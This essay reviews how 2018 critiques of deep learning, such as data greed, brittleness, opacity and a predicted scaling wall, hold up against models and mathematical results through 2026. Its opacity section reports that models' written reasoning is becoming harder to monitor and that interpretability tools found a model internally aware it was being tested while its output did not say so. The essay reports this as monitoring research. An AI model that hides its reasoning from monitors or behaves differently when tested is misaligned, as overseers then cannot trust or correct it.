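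The result complicates the charge that deep learning is greedy. An engineer who once needed thousands of labelled examples for a new task could now manage with a few dozen, or none. But the model had first been trained on 300 billion tokens, vastly more than any person reads in a lifetime, so Marcus was right that self-supervised systems would still need a lot of data. He was less right about learning from definitions. The "schmister" example in his 2018 paper relied on people's ability to use a new word as soon as they hear its definition. Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 a few examples with other words, then defined invented words such as "Gigamuru", and it could use them in sentences. They did not score that test, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

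GPT-3's results on addition gave some support to each side. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in the training text, and the wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, so GPT-3 was apparently calculating rather than looking answers up. But its accuracy dropped to about 25% with four digits and 10% with five. A program that had the rule for addition would work equally well on numbers of any length, which was Marcus's point about f(x) = x.

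One forecast of diminishing returns had already failed by then. Earlier in 2020, a group of researchers noted that doubling model size had recently raised the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%. They concluded that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record of 68%, scoring 76% without examples in its prompt and 86% with them.

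### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus took the opposite view of the same models. On 10 March 2022 he published his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus. The title is more definite than the text, in which he wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits".

He had two general objections to the scaling laws. They measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding, and they are observations that could stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also cited research on models even larger than GPT-3, which suggested that size was helping less with truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense. GPT-3 itself still made ridiculous mistakes. Told that someone with a cold had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into their cranberry juice, it continued, "drink it. You are now dead." And in the 2021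 NetHack Challenge, a contest to play an old dungeon game whose map changes every time, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entry by three to one.

The first objection is sound, as GPT-3's arithmetic shows, but if the loss is a poor guide to abilities, a flattening loss would not prove that abilities had stopped improving either. NetHack is the best evidence, because everyone played the same game under the same rules. But it is only one game, and the people who wrote the winning program had coded their own knowledge of the game into it by hand.

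In June the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Marcus's lists of mistakes, though not to the essay itself, in *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in 2020. On a prompt about adding one trophy to two already on a table, GPT-2's total had been five, and the newer model's was three. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly he marked it. He also gave it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including the one about grape juice. Alexander argued that the listed failures were poor evidence because they kept disappearing in bigger models of the same kind, but he did not claim that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

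Marcus replied the next day, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that the chance of a right answer had gone up but that there had been "zero qualitative change". His collaborator Ernest Davis found a flaw in the test. Alexander had retried only the questions the old model got wrong, and a model that answers every question correctly half the time, at random, will get half of its failures right on a second try without having improved. When Davis ran the full set of questions on the newer model, he found a much smaller gain, and some answers had got worse. He also asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and the model reasoned step by step to an answer of nine months.

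Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he expected the same thing, but he did not see why Marcus thought improvement would stop short of human ability. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would conclude that she lacked some essential part of the mind. One child is a small sample, but the argument doesn't depend on her score. A system can fail at reasoning because it lacks something or because it has too little of it, and a list of failures is not enough to determine which.

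In the second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus said he had offered evidence but never proof. He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%, and the chance that it would need symbols at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%. He accepted bets on both, though neither can be settled until most people agree that AGI has arrived. He also finally defined the wall as "the stuff that isn't scaling", citing a new study with 442 authors that had found that larger models improved on many tasks but not on all of them.

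This claim is much better than the one in the column because anybody can test it by giving a task to models of increasing size. It is also narrower, since a wall of this sort can block progress in one area while the field moves quickly everywhere else. The wall may also be temporary. Anyone who stopped at models with 13 billion weights would have thought three-digit addition was part of it.

GPT-4 arrived in March 2023. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a forum post from that year, it answered all fifteen of the questions that Alexander had used. Some commenters objected that the questions were by then famous and probably in the training data. Another had tried a couple of variations and found that the model did just as well. Someone else suggested that if some class of problem would stay hard, somebody should be able to build a test that models failed year after year.

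In March 2024, Marcus reviewed his own essay claim by claim in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He wrote "still true" beside most of the claims and called the essay as a whole "right on the money". Many of the claims were that something had not happened yet, such as the replacement of radiologists, and claims like that are easy to get right over two years. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" since 2022, but said that the essay had been about the obstacles to general intelligence. Apart from updating the examples, he would have changed only the title, softening it slightly to make clear that progress in some directions did not mean progress in all of them.

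## How the four charges and the predicted wall stand in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems began solving well-known open problems in mathematics in large numbers. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by one of its models on 372 such problems. The company counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

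These systems are language models trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, is the same text prediction that produced GPT-3. The second, reinforcement learning, teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

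Mathematics suits this training unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The new proofs are therefore strong evidence against some of Pontin's charges but hardly any evidence against others.

### Greed

Self-supervised learning removed the need for labels in pretraining, but it worked best on text. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun, the method's leading advocate, says he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years and was surprised that such a simple method did so well on text. He explains that a language has a finite number of words, so a network can give each one a probability, but nobody knows how to do that for every picture that might come next in a video.

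The second stage of training brought back some of the human labour. People rate a model's answers, or experts write better ones for it to learn from. LeCun says this becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, because the number of possible questions is infinite. He makes an exception for programs and mathematical proofs. A computer can run the program or check the proof, so the system can grade its own attempts and practise as much as the electricity budget allows. That probably helps explain why AI systems improved so quickly at mathematics.

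It also means that some of the greed has shifted from data to computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that, going by what people said on Twitter, companies were spending more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He added that reinforcement learning yields relatively little learning for the computing it uses.

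The totals are still lower than many people had assumed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six for each weight and each token of training text. For GPT-3 that gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³

so most of the 2026 models used at most about 300 times as much computing as GPT-3. This is an enormous amount by any human standard, and Pontin's adjective still fits the training. It fits the trained model much less well. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result in OpenAI's release took the model between 1 million and 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000. An engineer in 2018 would have needed a new set of labelled examples for a far easier task.

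### Brittleness

An open problem is a severe test of transfer in one respect, because nobody has written down the answer, so it cannot be in the training data. But the model has trained on a great many mathematical problems, and an unsolved one is a harder task of the same kind, which makes the test mild in that respect. By contrast, the agent that failed at Breakout when researchers raised the paddle faced a game that had changed without becoming harder.

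OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9%. The failures are poor evidence of brittleness, since human mathematicians had failed on the same problems. A brittle system fails at easy tasks even though it can do difficult ones, and LeCun thinks this still happens. However many questions a company trains its model on, he says, there is "always a long tail" of others, and a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" when asked one of them. This is close to what Pontin wrote in 2018. LeCun doesn't say how often such failures occur, which is also the weakness of Domingos's remark about self-driving cars.

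Sutskever made a similar complaint in November 2025. He was puzzled that models scored so well on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, yet failed so badly in practical use, and he called their ability to generalise inadequate. He suspected that reinforcement learning might be partly to blame. If so, this is an old problem, in which training on tasks that resemble the test improves the score more than the ability. Both men spoke before the results of autumn 2026, and some of the failures they had in mind may no longer occur.

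The mathematical results do not settle whether the models are still brittle, because a proof checker hides brittleness. A model can make a hundred absurd attempts before the checker accepts a proof, and only the accepted proof counts. A self-driving car that meets something new on the road has no checker and gets one attempt. OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs within days and repaired fourteen others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, by 20 November, several AI proofs without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but none with one.

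### Opacity

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which the image networks of 2018 could not do. People can read this reasoning for signs of trouble, but it is becoming less reliable for this purpose. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), an account of research at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down. It also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

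The alternative is to look inside the network. When a model reads a passage, its units produce long lists of numbers called activations, which are as unreadable as the weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate them into ordinary words. The method starts with two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry real information about them.

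The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which matters because the training does not reward descriptions for being true, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still mislead a person.

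Lindsey reports that this kind of translation is proving feasible and that Anthropic runs monitors based on it, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A complete account of how a model works has proved much harder, and two of the leading teams have turned away from that goal. Over the past year, Anthropic's team moved its effort to work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Pontin went too far when he wrote that people cannot explain what networks produce, since they now can in some cases.

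The results have become opaque too. The Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas. But Pontin's inference from opacity to unreliability fails here. Lean checks the proof independently of how the network found it, so a transparent network would not make the proof any more certain.

Few decisions outside mathematics come with a check like that. In an article based on its 2024 report on technology, DCVC, the venture capital firm where Pontin now works, worries that hundreds of invisible AI systems will make small decisions about people's lives, such as those on insurance claims, with no practical means of appeal. The firm wants organisations to be able to explain and reverse such decisions. It also acknowledges rapid progress on benchmarks and calls the kind of intelligence involved "up for debate". The article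 fits well with the 2018 column, but it is unsigned, so it is evidence of the firm's opinion and not of Pontin's.

### The Unique Games proof

The best evidence on the charge of shallowness comes from a problem about simple equations. Each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. With a clock of five hours, for example:

x₁ − x₂ = 1
x₂ − x₃ = 1
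x₁ − x₃ = 0

Adding the first two gives x₁ − x₃ = 2, which contradicts the third, so at most two of the three can hold. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns very large systems of this kind. It says that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method for doing so would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. If the conjecture is true, nobody can improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods for many practical optimisation problems.

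OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read it that night and sent her reactions to Aaronson, her husband, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without an AI's help, but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code". In proofs like this, a code is a way of writing down a value with so much repetition that a few spot checks will expose a false one. Earlier attempts had used two established codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck.

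Moshkovitz's first impressions, sent by text message at night, are weak evidence, but she kept the same view after spending several weeks on the proof with Khot and other specialists. In a talk abstract that Aaronson reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she still located the innovation in "a new code construction", and the talk explained how the code avoids the limits of the two older codes. She had hoped to prove the conjecture herself and had no obvious motive to exaggerate the machine's originality.

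Other results in the release look more like skilful combinations of known methods. One paper proves that the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians do much of their work by using known tricks where nobody had thought to try them, and it is hard to see how a system could do this by matching surface patterns.

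But Pontin had used "shallow" to mean lacking innate knowledge and common sense. The Unique Games proof shows that a system that starts from random weights can get beyond the superficial. It doesn't test common sense, because constructing a code doesn't require knowing how a cup falls off a table.

LeCun is now nearly as severe as Pontin was about AI's grasp of the physical world. He says current systems do not come close to animals in understanding their surroundings or in planning. He thinks they need a world model, which predicts what state would follow from the present one after an imagined action. A system with such a model could work through the results of a sequence of actions before taking any of them, even in situations it had never encountered. LeCun is working on his own method for this, so he has a stake in the argument.

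LeCun's method does not support the other half of Pontin's charge, that the systems are missing innate knowledge. It trains one network to produce an abstract summary of a scene, and another to predict the next summary instead of every pixel of the next picture. LeCun compares this to describing a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of the position of each molecule. The first network has to learn which details to discard. LeCun thinks the systems lack common sense, but he expects them to acquire it by learning, without innate knowledge.

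### The wall

AI progress in mathematics has sped up since 2018, which is evidence against the predicted wall. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The models were not just finding counterexamples, which made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

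The wall was predicted for many fields besides mathematics, so a broader measure is useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a statistical method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so the index can compare two models that did not take all the same tests. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of a trend of about 14 points a year. An unreleased Anthropic model from the same month scored markedly higher on the company's own combined measure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

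An index like this can only include abilities that somebody has built a test for, so Marcus could be right about abilities it leaves out. In 2022 he defined the wall as "the stuff that isn't scaling", which could still include common sense about the physical world. Models have also become harder to test as they improve, as the research organisation METR reported in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

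The pretraining loss, which the scaling laws describe, began to fall much faster in OpenAI's models in early 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. At those rates, the loss falls more in nine months on the new line than in four years on the old one.

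Nine months is a short period, and one company's code may not be typical of text in general. As djbinder recalls, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the middle of 2025, a few years after people had been mocking such models for failing to multiply reliably. The loss was falling slowly at the time, and anyone who had seen only this curve could reasonably have announced that deep learning had hit a wall. Marcus was right when he objected in 2022 that the loss is a poor measure of understanding, so abilities could grow quickly while the loss barely moved.

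### What drove the gains

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing power. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also cites reinforcement learning. His emphasis on methods is striking because he was first author of the paper that did most to make scaling respectable. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which new methods work.

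Sutskever had similarly divided the history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He said that models a hundred times bigger would be better but would not transform what AI can do, and that "something important" would still be missing. His forecast was only about size, so the advances of 2026 don't refute it if they came mainly from new methods, as Kaplan's account suggests.

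This gives the critics of 2018 a partial defense. Chollet had limited his claims to the techniques then current, and Marcus had warned of a wall only "without new approaches". If most of the progress since then came from better methods, the predicted wall was never tested.

But the new methods look very little like the ones the critics were asking for. The transformer dates from 2017, before the column, and researchers were already using reinforcement learning to train networks to play Breakout. LeCun had recommended self-supervised learning, while Marcus had doubted that it would bring open-ended inference any closer. Deep learning researchers used these methods to build theorem-proving systems, training large networks to reduce an error or increase a reward. Brooks had suggested in 2019 that a new concept might be decades away, but the researchers did not have to wait that long. This reading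 fits the history better than the other, because a prediction rules out little if any improvement in method can excuse its failure.

LeCun's latest warning has the same difficulty. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end" with large language models, and called for systems that understand the physical world, according to NYU (2026). In his conversation with Manyika, he limited the criticism to "pure" language models, which produce one word after another without searching among alternatives. Some systems generate many possible answers and use a second network to pick the best, and LeCun says these "are no longer pure LLMs". A success by a system that searches would therefore not count against his warning, even if a company sold that system as a language model.

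Whether such systems are hybrids in Marcus's sense depends on what the added part does. Marcus counted DeepMind's Go programs as hybrids because they used tree search, and by that standard a language model that searches among its own answers also qualifies. A stricter standard would exclude it, because one neural network generates the candidates and another judges them. Lean is a better example because it is plainly symbolic AI. It made the proofs trustworthy, but its part in finding them is less clear. Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean certificate, so a full formal check was apparently not essential to finding the rest.

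Companies also wrap their models in other software, and outsiders can seldom tell how much it contributes. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The startup had used its own software around an unreleased Claude model, and Aaronson wrote that he did not know what role the software had played. Researchers could measure the contribution in any such system by giving the same model the same problems with and without the search, the checker and the surrounding software, and counting how many it solves each time.
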